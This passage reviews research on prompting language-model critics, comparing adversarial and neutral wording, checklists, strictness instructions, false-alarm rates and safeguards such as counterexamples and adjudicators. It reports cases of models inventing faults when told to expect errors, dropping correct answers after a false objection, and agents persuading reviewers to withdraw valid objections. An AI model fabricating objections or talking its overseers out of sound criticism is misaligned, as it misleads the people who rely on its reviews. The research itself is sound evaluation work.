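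Before the generator wrote any code for a feature, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it, then negotiated with the evaluator until they agreed on a contract. One contract had 27 criteria for the level editor of a game-making program. These criteria resemble the list of expected results in the worked prompt, except that the generator wrote the first draft. If the generator had misread the request and the evaluator had not noticed this in the proposal, both agents would have worked to the wrong standard.

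Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly. Claude Opus 4.6 made the evaluator unnecessary on easier tasks, but the evaluator still caught gaps in harder ones. In a music production program, for example, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

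The account doesn't show how much the prompt's tuned wording contributed, because the evaluator was also a separate agent with explicit criteria and could operate the application in a browser. The full system, which also included a planning agent, cost over 20 times as much as the single-agent baseline. The engineer later removed parts of the system one at a time, but didn't compare a neutral prompt with a sceptical one while keeping the rest fixed. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work, which suggests that wording and separation may work best together.

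### A hostile tone is not a procedure

The worked prompt doesn't require a hostile tone. "You are a ruthless reviewer who despises sloppy code" sounds more adversarial, but it doesn't specify what the critic should examine, what would justify an objection, or what to do when it finds nothing. A critic could adopt that tone and still count the return window from the order date, so it might approve that logic while attacking the variable names.

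Many prompts mix the two. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) includes a reviewer with a "skeptical and adversarial stance" that must assume by default that its input may contain flaws. This attitude is vaguer than a default verdict because it doesn't specify whether the reviewer should approve work in which it finds no flaw. But the prompt also names kinds of error to look for, such as unverified assumptions and calculation mistakes.

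A harsher tone may do little more than make a critic object more often. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) varied the guidelines for OpenAI's code reviewer from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible. Asking for more findings caught more real bugs but also produced more false reports. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole code repository and run code. The paper did not test hostile wording, and this improvement came from tools, but it suggests that a critic judges more accurately when it has more evidence. Prompts that make the critic work out cases or trace inputs therefore look more promising than a harsher persona.

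### Coverage criteria instead of a stance

Moreira (2026), in *IACDM*, goes further and argues that an adversarial persona can't make a model a reliable critic. Moreira reasons that models tend to affirm what they are shown, and that this can soften their criticism even when they play a harsh critic. Explicit criteria require the model to cover certain questions regardless of that tendency. IACDM (Interactive Adversarial Convergence Development Methodology) is a method for developing software with AI. The model examines a software design through up to 19 "lenses", each with a question about one class of failure, such as what the design assumes without stating it. It records the results in a table with a row or column for every module and lens, so gaps in the review are visible.

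Moreira tested whether the lenses overlap. Over twelve projects, the model reported 1,100 findings, and every lens produced some that no other lens did. On average, only 11% of a lens's findings overlapped with those of other lenses. So the criteria lead the model to raise different points, but the experiment had no group with an adversarial persona and no group without the method. The same model also produced both the designs and the findings. If a model usually reports gaps when asked for them, 19 different questions could yield 19 distinct sets of objections even if many were false. Moreira acknowledges that it is still open whether IACDM works better than direct prompting.

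The support for structured critique in general comes from studies of human reviewers, so it doesn't establish what works for a language model. In Perspective-Based Reading, each reviewer reads a document from an assigned viewpoint, such as a user's or a tester's. Moreira cites experiments in which teams covered more defects with this method than with their usual technique, and a later replication that found no significant difference between the viewpoints.

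The experiment revealed a practical weakness of coverage criteria. Some lenses apply only under stated conditions, and two of these were never used in the first seven projects because their conditions described an organisation, such as one with several teams, while their questions were about the software. Moreira had to rewrite the conditions. A critic prompt can fail silently in the same way if it limits a check to "international orders" when the fault also affects domestic ones.

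IACDM also keeps adversarial questions. After writing each module, the model must say where the code departs from the specification, because Moreira expects that asking whether the code is correct would invite agreement. The argument against relying on a persona is therefore compatible with asking for reasons the work is wrong. IACDM needs such questions because a model inclined to agree could approve every cell of a coverage table.

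For the shop, adding a criterion about what each period is measured from looks more useful than making the prompt more hostile, because the criterion directs the critic to the mistake. Four prompts would test this more generally: one with coverage criteria, one with an adversarial request, one with both and one with neither. If Moreira is right, the criteria should improve discrimination with or without the adversarial request, and adding the request should mostly change how often the critic objects.

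## What experiments show about adversarial wording

No published experiment appears to test a same-prompt critic and an adversarial critic on the same errors by their own model and report false alarms for both. The existing studies have only part of this design. To judge each one, it helps to ask whether detection rose, whether false alarms rose, and whether the critic's own model made the errors.

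Some studies had models review their own answers but did not measure how the wording of the request affects the share of errors they notice. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings but measured only the accuracy of the final answers. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* compared different reviewers without varying the wording. A model reviewing its own answers caught a larger share of errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

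*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) compares six critic prompts for agents that debate how to clean data. The most aggressive prompt tells the critic to "find errors and challenge every claim". Others remove the adversarial language, describe the critic as a collaborator, supply a checklist or give almost no instructions. On one error-detection benchmark, every critic tested raised F1, by 12.3 to 27.2 points, and the collaborator did best. On a generation task, only the checklist (+1.2 points) and the minimal prompt (+1.1) helped, which the paper attributes to these critics raising fewer issues. Because F1 combines misses and false objections, the scores don't show which changed. Still, the results don't support assuming that a more aggressive critic is better.

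### Asking for violations

Among studies that report false alarms, the closest to a test of an adversarial request comes from computer security. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 pieces of C and C++ code with known vulnerabilities and 435 benign counterparts. They used a neutral prompt to ask the models to review the code and identify whether it was safe or vulnerable, and another prompt to ask for potential violations of secure coding guidelines. The code came from public projects, so the models were not reviewing their own errors.

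Asking for violations raised detection by an average of 16.1 percentage points over the neutral prompt. But false alarms rose by about 20 points, judging by the study's rates for each model. The table shows six of the eight models, with *d*′ calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Neutral prompt: detection / false alarms | Asked for violations: detection / false alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
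| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% / 28% | 65% / 64% | 0.14 → 0.02 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39% / 38% | 76% / 75% | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52% / 49% | 68% / 64% | 0.07 → 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 63% | 92% / 92% | 0.27 → 0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% / 86% | 94% / 93% | 0.21 → 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% / 80% | 97% / 94% | 0.55 → 0.27 |

DeepSeek's detection rate nearly doubled, but the model also became equally ready to object to benign code, which a test of only vulnerable code would have missed. Of the eight models, only LLaMA 3.3 showed a rise in *d*′. Most of the individual changes are small enough to be chance, but nothing suggests that the request made the models better at distinguishing vulnerable code from benign code.

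Other cues that might raise suspicion did no better. Warning that a missed vulnerability could cause a security breach left average detection almost the same as with the neutral prompt. Shahriar and colleagues also told models that a junior developer had written the code, or that an automated analysis had marked it as vulnerable. They tested two versions of each kind of cue on the eight models. The cue raised detection by more than it raised false alarms in only 14 of the 48 combinations, none of which involved the three commercial models.

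Some of the added detections were right only by accident. GPT-5.2 was more likely to flag code as vulnerable when the prompt attributed it to a senior security engineer. The researchers examined nine vulnerable samples that the model flagged under that prompt but otherwise called safe. It had found the actual flaw in two and part of it in another two. In the other five, it described something other than the actual flaw.

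The models in this experiment could barely tell vulnerable code from benign code, even with the neutral prompt. A critic that discriminates this poorly can do little except object more or less often, whatever its instructions. The models also had to explain each verdict in at most ten words, which the researchers acknowledge may have constrained the models' reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show how the same request would affect a critic that can check its suspicions.

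### Naming what to check

A list of error types worked better in *Critical or Compliant?*, where it greatly improved the detection of missing steps in reasoning chains. GPT-4V wrote the chains to explain moral judgments about pictured social situations, and the researchers then removed a step, introduced a contradiction or invented a detail. The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The prompt with the list defined the three error types and asked which of them, if any, was present. A third prompt also told the judge to check for a missing premise.

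| Prompt | False alarms | Missing step found | Contradiction found | Invented detail found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| List of error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at missing steps | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

The list also improved detection of contradictions (*d*′ rose from about 1.5 to 2.9) and invented details (from 1.8 to 3.2), although the paper describes detection of both as largely insensitive to wording.

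The prompt aimed at missing steps caught fewer contradictions and invented details than the list did. It caught about as many as the generic prompt but raised far more false alarms, so its *d*′ for contradictions was only about 0.9. Writing the whole prompt around one suspected kind of error could therefore produce a worse critic for other kinds.

The list had two advantages that it might not have in use. First, it named exactly the errors that the researchers had planted, whereas a builder has to guess which errors will occur. The paper makes a similar point, that the errors most in need of detection are those nobody has anticipated. Second, the researchers kept an altered chain only if a model judge, using the same three error types, confirmed that it contained the intended error and no other, which may have favoured the list. The experiment also used planted errors rather than errors the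 judge had made itself.

The list also may not count as adversarial wording, because the generic prompt already asked about errors and the list added no instruction to be suspicious. It defined omissions and classed them as errors, which the judge may not have done otherwise. People often leave out steps that seem obvious, so a reader without instructions about omissions can reasonably accept an incomplete argument.

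*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), an audit of model-written reviews of scientific papers, also found that a list of checks raised detection. Alharbi inserted 145 errors that a careful reader could find into 55 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. In one example, the abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results give 2.25. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. They found 22.2% when the prompt told them to compare numbers in the abstract with the results, compare claims about figures with the images, and check that references to figures and tables matched their content.

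An error counted as found only if the review identified both its location and its nature, so a reviewer could not raise its score just by sounding more critical. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a better search than a count of rejections would be. But Alharbi never tried the verification prompt on unaltered papers, so the study did not measure its false-alarm rate. The reviewers might have raised many more false objections, so we can't tell whether they got better at distinguishing real errors from sound work.

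As in *Critical or Compliant?*, the instructions matched the errors fairly closely. The prompt told the models to look for altered numbers and false descriptions of figures, and many of the planted errors were of these kinds. Pixtral-Large proposed the errors and later judged whether the reviews had found them, though Alharbi checked 63 of its judgments and agreed with 92.1%. The errors it proposed were deliberate contradictions in other people's work, so the experiment didn't test the critic on its own mistakes. Even with the more specific instructions, the models missed 78% of the errors.

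More specific instructions can also raise false alarms. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models checked whether citations, some of them corrupted by the researchers, supported the claims attached to them. Adding instructions to base the check on the cited page helped the models detect more of the hardest errors but also increased false alarms. The paper's explanation is that the instructions made the models more sceptical of every citation, including the sound ones. A prompt can evidently change both what the critic looks for and how readily it objects, and the second effect may undo much of the benefit of the first.

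The results in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) are mixed too. It measures the share of a reviewer's objections to unaltered papers that a panel judged clearly false, which differs from a false-alarm rate. On astrophysics papers, a structured review prompt lowered this share from 8.7% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5 but raised it from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude. On machine learning papers, it raised the share for all three providers' models. For GPT-5.5 on those papers, however, the number of false objections fell from 12 to 9, and the share rose only because the total number of objections fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69.

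### Strict and lenient instructions

Telling a model explicitly to be strict or lenient tests its threshold more directly. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, first ran such a test on five open models checking solutions to math problems. People had verified that the solutions were correct, so any reported error was a false alarm. Under the lenient instruction, models were told that subtle errors were very rare and that reviewers were criticized far more for a false report than for a missed error.

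The models responded very differently. The lenient instruction lowered false alarms by 13.9 percentage points on Ministral-3-14B and 4.1 on Qwen3.6-27B. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B it lowered them by only 1.8 points, which was not clearly different from zero. An instruction to be strict, however, raised that model's false alarms by 12.3 points, and even a sentence meant as a plain restatement raised them by 6.8. Two Gemma models did not respond clearly to any of these instructions.

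A strict instruction that works on one model may therefore do nothing on another, and an apparently neutral sentence may not be neutral. The screen's results cover only false alarms, so they don't show how many more errors the strict instruction would have caught. The screen also tested critics on solutions written by other models.

Safety judges often respond even more strongly to a stated threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged whether test items were safe, first under a strict rubric and then under a lenient one. Switching rubrics reversed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe. These reversals don't count as errors, because the models were following the rubric, but they show how easily wording can change a verdict when the judge gains no new information about the item.

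Signal detection theory assumes that an adversarial instruction changes the response threshold, *c*, but not discrimination, *d*′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption in 14 comparisons where the models' answers were not already close to all yes or all no. Attempts to bias the responses reliably moved *c* in all 14 but *d*′ in only three, and the average change in *d*′ was 0.10. The assumption therefore holds well enough to be useful, but a shift in threshold can come with a small change in discrimination in either direction.

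### How an earlier audit makes a critic more lenient

Mazaheri and Mazaheri's main experiment kept the review request the same and changed what came before it. This is relevant to any system that reviews and repairs several pieces of work in one long conversation, because the critic's threshold can change even if its instructions don't.

Before each new review, the researchers placed a completed exchange in which the model had audited a solution to a different mathematical problem and then, when asked, produced the corrected solution. They saved 50 of these exchanges for each model. The new problem, its solution and the instructions were identical in every condition. In the control reviews, the earlier exchange was of similar length, but the model had only restated a problem in its own words.

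Compared with that control, the earlier audit and repair lowered false alarms on all three models and with all five wordings of the review request. The reduction ranged from 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, or 9% to 25% of the control's false alarms. The unrelated exchange by itself had little effect on two models and slightly raised false alarms on the third, so earlier conversation alone doesn't explain the reduction.

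To test whether the models had become more accurate or only more lenient, the researchers ran the same conditions on 929 solutions with known errors. For Ministral with the main wording, false alarms fell from 69.1% without any earlier exchange to 62.6% after an audit and repair, and detection fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. The response criterion *c* therefore moved from about −1.18 to −1.02, while sensitivity, *d*′, barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40.

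The pattern was similar elsewhere. *c* moved towards fewer objections in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and 13 of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the changes in *d*′ remained significant. Discrimination may still have improved by an amount too small for this experiment to detect, because 13 of the 15 estimates were slightly positive and the test for *d*′ was only half as sensitive as the one for *c*.

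These models were far better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the models in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment. With the main wording, the published rates give a *d*′ of about 2.2 for Qwen3.6-27B and 2.0 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The threshold result therefore also holds for critics that do much better than guessing.

On Ministral, an earlier exchange in which the model had found and corrected a real error lowered false alarms by a further 4.1 to 5.9 points. This is the opposite of what one might expect from work by Sid-Ali Temkit (2026), which Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite, where models' judgments drifted towards the tone of the preceding conversation, especially when that tone was negative. The two Qwen models did not show this reduction consistently. On one of them, most of the supposed corrections still ended by declaring the solution correct, so they did not provide a fair test.

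The researchers also replaced the repair with a restatement of the audit's conclusion. This still lowered false alarms compared with the unrelated exchange in 12 of the 15 combinations, and asking for a repair lowered them further in 10. The audit and the repair both seem to contribute, in proportions that differ between models. The researchers do not claim to know why.

The leniency helped here because the models had been objecting too much. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 wrong, eight defensible on a stricter reading, and one a sign of a probable mistake in the benchmark. The average of the detection rate and the share of correct solutions accepted rose in all 15 combinations. A critic that was already too lenient would have become worse.

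When the two Qwen models could reason before answering, false alarms without an earlier exchange fell from 18.5% to 6.3% on one and from 23.2% to 5.9% on the other. The earlier audit had a much smaller effect, lowering false alarms by a further 1.3 and 1.1 points compared with the unrelated exchange. The change was again in *c*, with no detectable change in *d*′, but this time overall accuracy did not improve. The researchers had chosen the three models because they responded to framing, and on one of the excluded Gemma models the earlier audit raised false alarms slightly. All the solutions came from a benchmark, so this experiment does not test critics on their own errors either.

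Telling the model about a future repair had a different effect from an actual earlier repair. The researchers added one sentence to the request, for instance that the model would later have to correct the solution itself. On the two Qwen models, *d*′ changed significantly in 13 of these comparisons and fell in all 13. The only significant change on Ministral was a rise. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also cite Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen (2026), who found that asking for explanations and fixes in the same reply led models to misjudge correct code more often. An extra task that seems to encourage careful work can therefore make a critic less accurate, so the worked prompt's demand for detailed reasons is worth testing for the same effect.

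### Changing strictness inside the model

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, changed a critic's threshold without changing its prompt. Their critics were models that check a mathematical solution step by step and write a paragraph about each step. Qwen3-8B's explanations often just repeated the faulty calculation when it wrongly accepted a step, and often treated a matter of style as an error in reasoning when it wrongly rejected one. This suggested that the model had reached a verdict before writing the paragraph meant to justify it.

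To test this, the researchers had the model review each of 500 wrong solutions 16 times. They kept the solutions that it had accepted at least once and whose error it had located at least once. They recorded the model's internal activity at the break just before the paragraph about the faulty step, and calculated the average difference between the reviews that caught the error and those that accepted the solution. Adding this difference to the model's activity during a new review made the model stricter. A similar procedure made it more lenient.

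In one published example, the critic accepts a wrong simplification in its original review, but in the stricter review it calculates that −16 + 100 is 84 and identifies the mistake. Making the critic stricter can therefore lead to real checking in some cases. Across all the solutions, however, a stricter critic tended to catch more errors but also reject more correct work, and a more lenient one tended to do the reverse. The solutions came from models other than the critic.

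The researchers improved on this trade-off by estimating from the critic's internal activity whether each solution was likely to be correct, then making the critic stricter or more lenient accordingly. This method scored higher than automatically optimised prompts on the measure that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. It could do so because it used evidence about the particular solution, whereas "be strict" in a prompt applies equally to every solution.

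### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

Research on human groups gives some support to assigning someone to criticise. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they got only the recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in others than people assigned to play devil's advocate did.

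A critic model instructed to object resembles an assigned advocate. A critic that works out the expected result before seeing the code, and then finds a conflict, is somewhat closer to a sincere dissenter because its objection rests on its own answer. The comparison is limited, since the human experiments measured decisions and ideas rather than detection and false alarms, and sincere dissent may work partly because people respond differently to someone who means what they say.

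### Does wording change discrimination or only the threshold?

The table sets the main results against the three questions, with changes in percentage points.

| Change to the critic | Detection | False alarms | Own model's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for violations (Shahriar and colleagues) | +16 | about +20 | No |
| Given a list of error types (*Critical or Compliant?*) | +48 for missing steps | No change | No, planted |
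| Aimed at missing steps, compared with the list (*Critical or Compliant?*) | +11 for missing steps | +30 | No, planted |
| Told to cross-check a paper (Alharbi) | +10 | Not measured | No, planted |
| Told to be strict, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Mazaheri and Mazaheri) | Not reported | +12 | No |
| Made stricter internally (Zhou and colleagues) | Rose | Rose | No |

This evidence suggests that a general request to be suspicious or look for faults mostly moves the critic's threshold for reporting an error. Shahriar and colleagues provide the most direct support, but the models they tested had little ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Mazaheri and Mazaheri partly offset this weakness, since they found a similar pattern in better critics when they changed the context. The support is still incomplete because nobody seems to have measured both detection and false alarms for a plainly adversarial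 request on a critic with good discrimination.

Wording can change discrimination when it adds something the critic would not otherwise have considered. The list of error types made missing steps count as errors, and Dong's rewritten task text clarified what each program had to do. Neither made the critic more hostile. Wording can also reduce discrimination, as the narrow focus on missing steps did.

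For the shop's critic, this suggests that the list of error types and the cases worked out in advance are more likely to improve its judgment than "find reasons why this code may be wrong". The request for faults may still be useful if the critic approves too much, because it can lower the critic's threshold for objecting. The builder can first measure whether it does approve too much. A critic that already objects to most correct work under a neutral prompt, as GPT-5.2 and Ministral did in these experiments, needs a higher threshold or better evidence, and an adversarial prompt would lower the threshold further.

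It is unclear how far these findings apply to a model's own errors. Adversarial wording might help more there, because a critic that favours its own work starts with too high a threshold for objecting. But some of those errors come from missing knowledge, and self-attribution bias in a shared conversation reduces discrimination as well as moving the threshold, so the wording might instead help less. Khullar and colleagues tested instructions to judge fairly only in a new context, so their results do not settle the question.

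## Keeping false objections from doing harm

Suppose the shop's agent has corrected its function to count the 30 days from delivery, and an adversarial critic reviews the new version. The critic finds no real fault, but objects that the function never checks whether the customer has opened the packaging. The shop has no rule against opened packaging. If the system passes every objection to the agent as an instruction, the agent adds the check, and the shop starts refusing customers who have opened their parcels.

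False objections sent to people waste their time and can make them give up on the reports altogether. Agarwal cites the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer program and used to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The project closed that scheme after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

### Why critics invent faults

If a critic is prompted to "find reasons why this code may be wrong" and the code has no fault, a plausible invented reason fits the request better than an empty list. Yang (2026) tested an extreme form of this pressure to invent errors in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* by telling models how many errors to expect.

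Yang gave six models 123 short passages from essays, each with three to seven language errors, and told them that each passage had either two more or two fewer errors than it did. Two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average when given the higher number, which was four above the lower one. The counts from two Gemini models hardly changed, though they were too low with every prompt. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five invalid ones, including four about spaces that weren't there.

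A critic prompt should therefore never set a quota such as "list at least three problems". Stating that the text had errors had a much smaller effect, significantly changing the count in only two of the six models, by about 0.6 errors. But every passage did contain errors, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat flawless work.

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) asked three models to judge correct solutions to more than 700 programming tasks. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, 22.0% when it also had to explain its answer, and 11.0% when it had to explain and then fix any fault. The other two models also became stricter, but by much less.

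A later study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), added a faulty version of each program and tested five models. On the largest set of tasks, asking for an explanation and a fix cut the number of faulty programs GPT-4o accepted from 19 to nearly none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks, the published rates give a *d*′ of 1.29 with either prompt, so only its threshold for rejecting a program changed. Mistral Small, however, rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its answer.

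These prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a model could not have reasoned its way to a rejection while writing the explanation. The request alone seems to have made the models stricter, perhaps because asking for a fix suggests that something needs fixing.

The order of verdict and explanation matters in its own right. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had twelve models review 114 pairs of circuit designs, each pair consisting of a correct and a faulty version. The prompt was neutral, yet the models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed faulty ones only 59 times. False-alarm rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Mahmud then varied the prompt for three models that had given short answers:

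| Change to the prompt | Average effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reason before verdict | +8 points |
| Verdict first, with an instruction to trace the logic | −1 point |
| Reason before verdict, with the instruction to trace the logic | +11 to +16 points (range over the three models) |

The gains came mostly from fewer false alarms. Models that gave their verdict first sometimes reached the opposite conclusion while explaining it, after they had already answered. The worked prompt for the shop's critic puts the verdict last and doesn't ask for a fix, and both choices should help.

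Most false objections concern what the code does, so telling a critic to ignore style would remove few of them. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the reasons models gave for rejecting correct code and found few complaints about style or speed. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without an example that could prove it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement the task didn't contain, 13.2% claimed an error at a boundary value, and 11.7% misread the task.

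Jin and Chen also tried a prompt that asks the model to describe what the task requires, then describe what the code does, and then compare the two. GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct solutions with this prompt, up from 52.4% with the yes-or-no question. They tested it only on correct code, so the prompt may also lead the model to accept more incorrect code.

### When the generator acts on every objection

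The earlier example of 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, shows what false objections cost when every objection leads to a repair. The neutral critic flags 60 wrong outputs and 40 correct ones, while the adversarial critic flags 120 wrong and 160 correct. Suppose the generator tries to repair everything the critic flags. It fixes a share *r* of the wrong outputs and breaks a share *b* of the correct ones. The change in the number of correct outputs is then

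*r* × (wrong outputs flagged) − *b* × (correct outputs flagged).

If the generator fixes half of the wrong outputs it works on, the neutral critic gains 30 − 40*b* correct outputs and the adversarial critic gains 60 − 160*b*.

| Share of flagged correct outputs that repair breaks (*b*) | Neutral critic | Adversarial critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +22 | +28 |
| 0.25 | +20 | +20 |
| 0.4 | +14 | −4 |

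The adversarial prompt is therefore better than the neutral one only if repair breaks less than a quarter of the correct outputs it touches. Above 37.5%, it is worse than having no critic. These limits depend on how often the generator is wrong, so a critic that helped an older model can do harm after an upgrade. If a better generator got only 50 of the 1,000 outputs wrong and the critics' rates stayed the same, then at *b* = 0.2 the neutral critic would cause a net loss of 2 correct outputs and the adversarial one a net loss of 23.

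*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) gives a rough idea of realistic values. In the study, models answered questions, an auditor that did not know the right answers reviewed their reasoning, and the models then revised. On questions about cause and effect, 48% to 55% of detected errors stayed uncorrected, which fits the assumption that repair fixes half. Models gave up correct answers at a rate of 2.1% in mathematics but 30.1% on the causal questions. With these rates as values of *b*, the adversarial critic gains more in mathematics (57, compared with 29 for the neutral critic), while the neutral critic gains more on causal questions (18, compared with 12). The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study did not measure *b* as defined here, so a builder should measure it directly. This can be done by running one round of repair on correct outputs that the critic has flagged, then repeating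 the tests that showed the outputs were correct.

The tone of an objection can also affect how many correct answers a model abandons. Chang and Geng compared a polite auditor with an authoritative one. The authoritative tone worked better on math questions that each contained a planted wrong hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 95.4% to 98.0% after an authoritative audit and fell to 94.4% after a polite one. On causal questions, the authoritative tone made GPT-3.5 abandon correct answers more often, by 14.8 percentage points, without correcting more errors. It made Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandon more correct answers but also correct more wrong ones, while GPT-4o hardly changed.

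A false objection can do harm even when it is phrased politely. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly calculated that some fees exceeded a budget by $9,500. A polite auditor suggested that the planted hint of $11,403 might mean the model had overlooked a setup fee. The model agreed, assumed a fee that appears nowhere in the problem, and changed its answer to $11,403.

Repeated rounds give a critic more chances to reject a correct answer. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had GPT-4 solve number puzzles, colour graphs and plan sequences of actions. The same model then checked each solution and used its own criticism to try again, for up to 15 rounds. In most tasks, the final answers were worse than without checking, because the model rejected many of its own valid solutions.

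GPT-4's results improved substantially when a program that never misjudged a solution did the checking instead. The content of the program's feedback made little difference, since GPT-4 kept most of the gain when it received no feedback and just tried again until the program accepted an answer. This suggests the benefit came mainly from never rejecting a valid solution or accepting an invalid one. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and newer models may judge their own solutions far better, but the arithmetic applies to any critic that sends work back.

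The easiest protection is to keep the original version. After each repair, the system can run the same tests on both versions and discard the repair if it fails a test that the original passed. This lowers *b* only for damage that the tests can detect, and the shop's two tests would not detect the new packaging rule.

### Requiring a counterexample

A stricter rule allows a repair only if the objection comes with a counterexample, which for code is an input that makes the program give a wrong result. The system runs the program on that input before the generator sees the objection. For the shop's original function, the late-arriving order of 1 March is a counterexample. A vague claim that the logic is wrong, the most common kind in Jin and Chen's study, does not meet this rule.

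Running the code can disprove a claim that every reviewer accepts. In one of Agarwal's searches for security flaws, ten reviewing agents agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, responded differently to different kinds of invalid message, which would help an attacker decrypt data. They had all made the same false assumption about how the library handles a forged message. Another agent compiled the library and ran a few test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so the flaw did not exist. Agarwal then required such a test before reporting any flaw.

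The drawback of requiring a counterexample is that a critic may be unable to produce one for a real error. Sinha, Goel and colleagues measured this in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), using 324 subtly wrong solutions to programming problems. OpenAI's o3-mini found a counterexample for 9.3% of them, although it could solve an estimated 48.7% of the problems, based on its competition rating. DeepSeek R1 found one for 5.8% and could solve an estimated 44.0%. Letting the models run code raised R1's share to 8.6% but did not help o3-mini. Even giving the models a correct solution for comparison helped little unless the prompt also told them to search for inputs on which the two programs differed.

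Those models are from early 2025, and the wrong solutions were hard to refute, so current critics may do much better on ordinary code. In later work, judging was also easier than solving when a model only had to give a verdict. The stronger models that Elasky and colleagues tested in 2026 solved 60% to 74% of their problems but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. A critic can evidently recognise many errors that it might not be able to show with a counterexample, so the system still needs the worked prompt's list of concerns.

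A counterexample also has to be right about the expected result. The critic that required unopened packaging could write a test in which the function must refuse an opened item, and the shop's correct function would fail it. The failure would show only that the function's output differs from the result the critic expected, and someone would have to check the requirements to see which is correct. A test can also measure the wrong thing. One of Agarwal's tests appeared to confirm a leak in an encryption library, but it had detected a value that the test itself had computed.

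Jin and Chen use the critic's proposed fix to check its objection. When a critic rejects a program and offers a corrected version, their filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. If both versions pass and behave alike, or if only the original passes, the filter discards the objection. If only the corrected version passes, the filter keeps it. On one of three sets of tasks, this cut the average false-alarm rate of five models from 54.8% to 16.3%. No model's miss rate rose by more than 2.5 percentage points on any of the sets.

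Much of this gain probably depends on the quality of the tests. The benchmark's tests are designed to separate right programs from wrong ones, so the filter had something close to an answer key. In practice, a critic mostly reviews code that has already passed the available tests. In the shop example, the original function and a corrected one would give the same results on every test in which the parcel arrives on the day of the order. If the additional tests didn't include a later delivery, the filter would reject a correct objection.

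### Adjudicating objections

An **adjudicator** decides whether an objection is valid before anyone acts on it. It can be a person, a program or another model call. The generator is a poor choice for this role because it has already committed to the work, and Greenblatt's agents often persuaded reviewers to drop correct objections.

An adjudicator has a narrower task than the critic because it only checks a specific claim. Its value depends on how well it separates true objections from false ones. The table shows the effect of several hypothetical safeguards on the adversarial critic's 280 objections in the example, again assuming that repair fixes half of the wrong outputs it touches and breaks 40% of the correct ones.

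| Safeguard | True objections kept | False objections kept | Change in correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 160 | −4 |
| Counterexample, found for 60% of true and 5% of false objections | 72 | 8 | +33 |
| Counterexample, found for 10% of true and 5% of false objections | 12 | 8 | +3 |
| Adjudicator that keeps 90% of true and 20% of false objections | 108 | 32 | +41 |
| Adjudicator that keeps half of each | 60 | 80 | −2 |

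An adjudicator that can't tell true objections from false ones only reduces the number of repairs, so it halves the loss without producing a gain. This could happen when the adjudicator is the same model as the critic and shares its false beliefs. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the same model is unlikely to help. Mahmud drew five verdicts per design from each of three models, and 93% to 94% of designs got the same verdict all five times. Voting lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.3 points.

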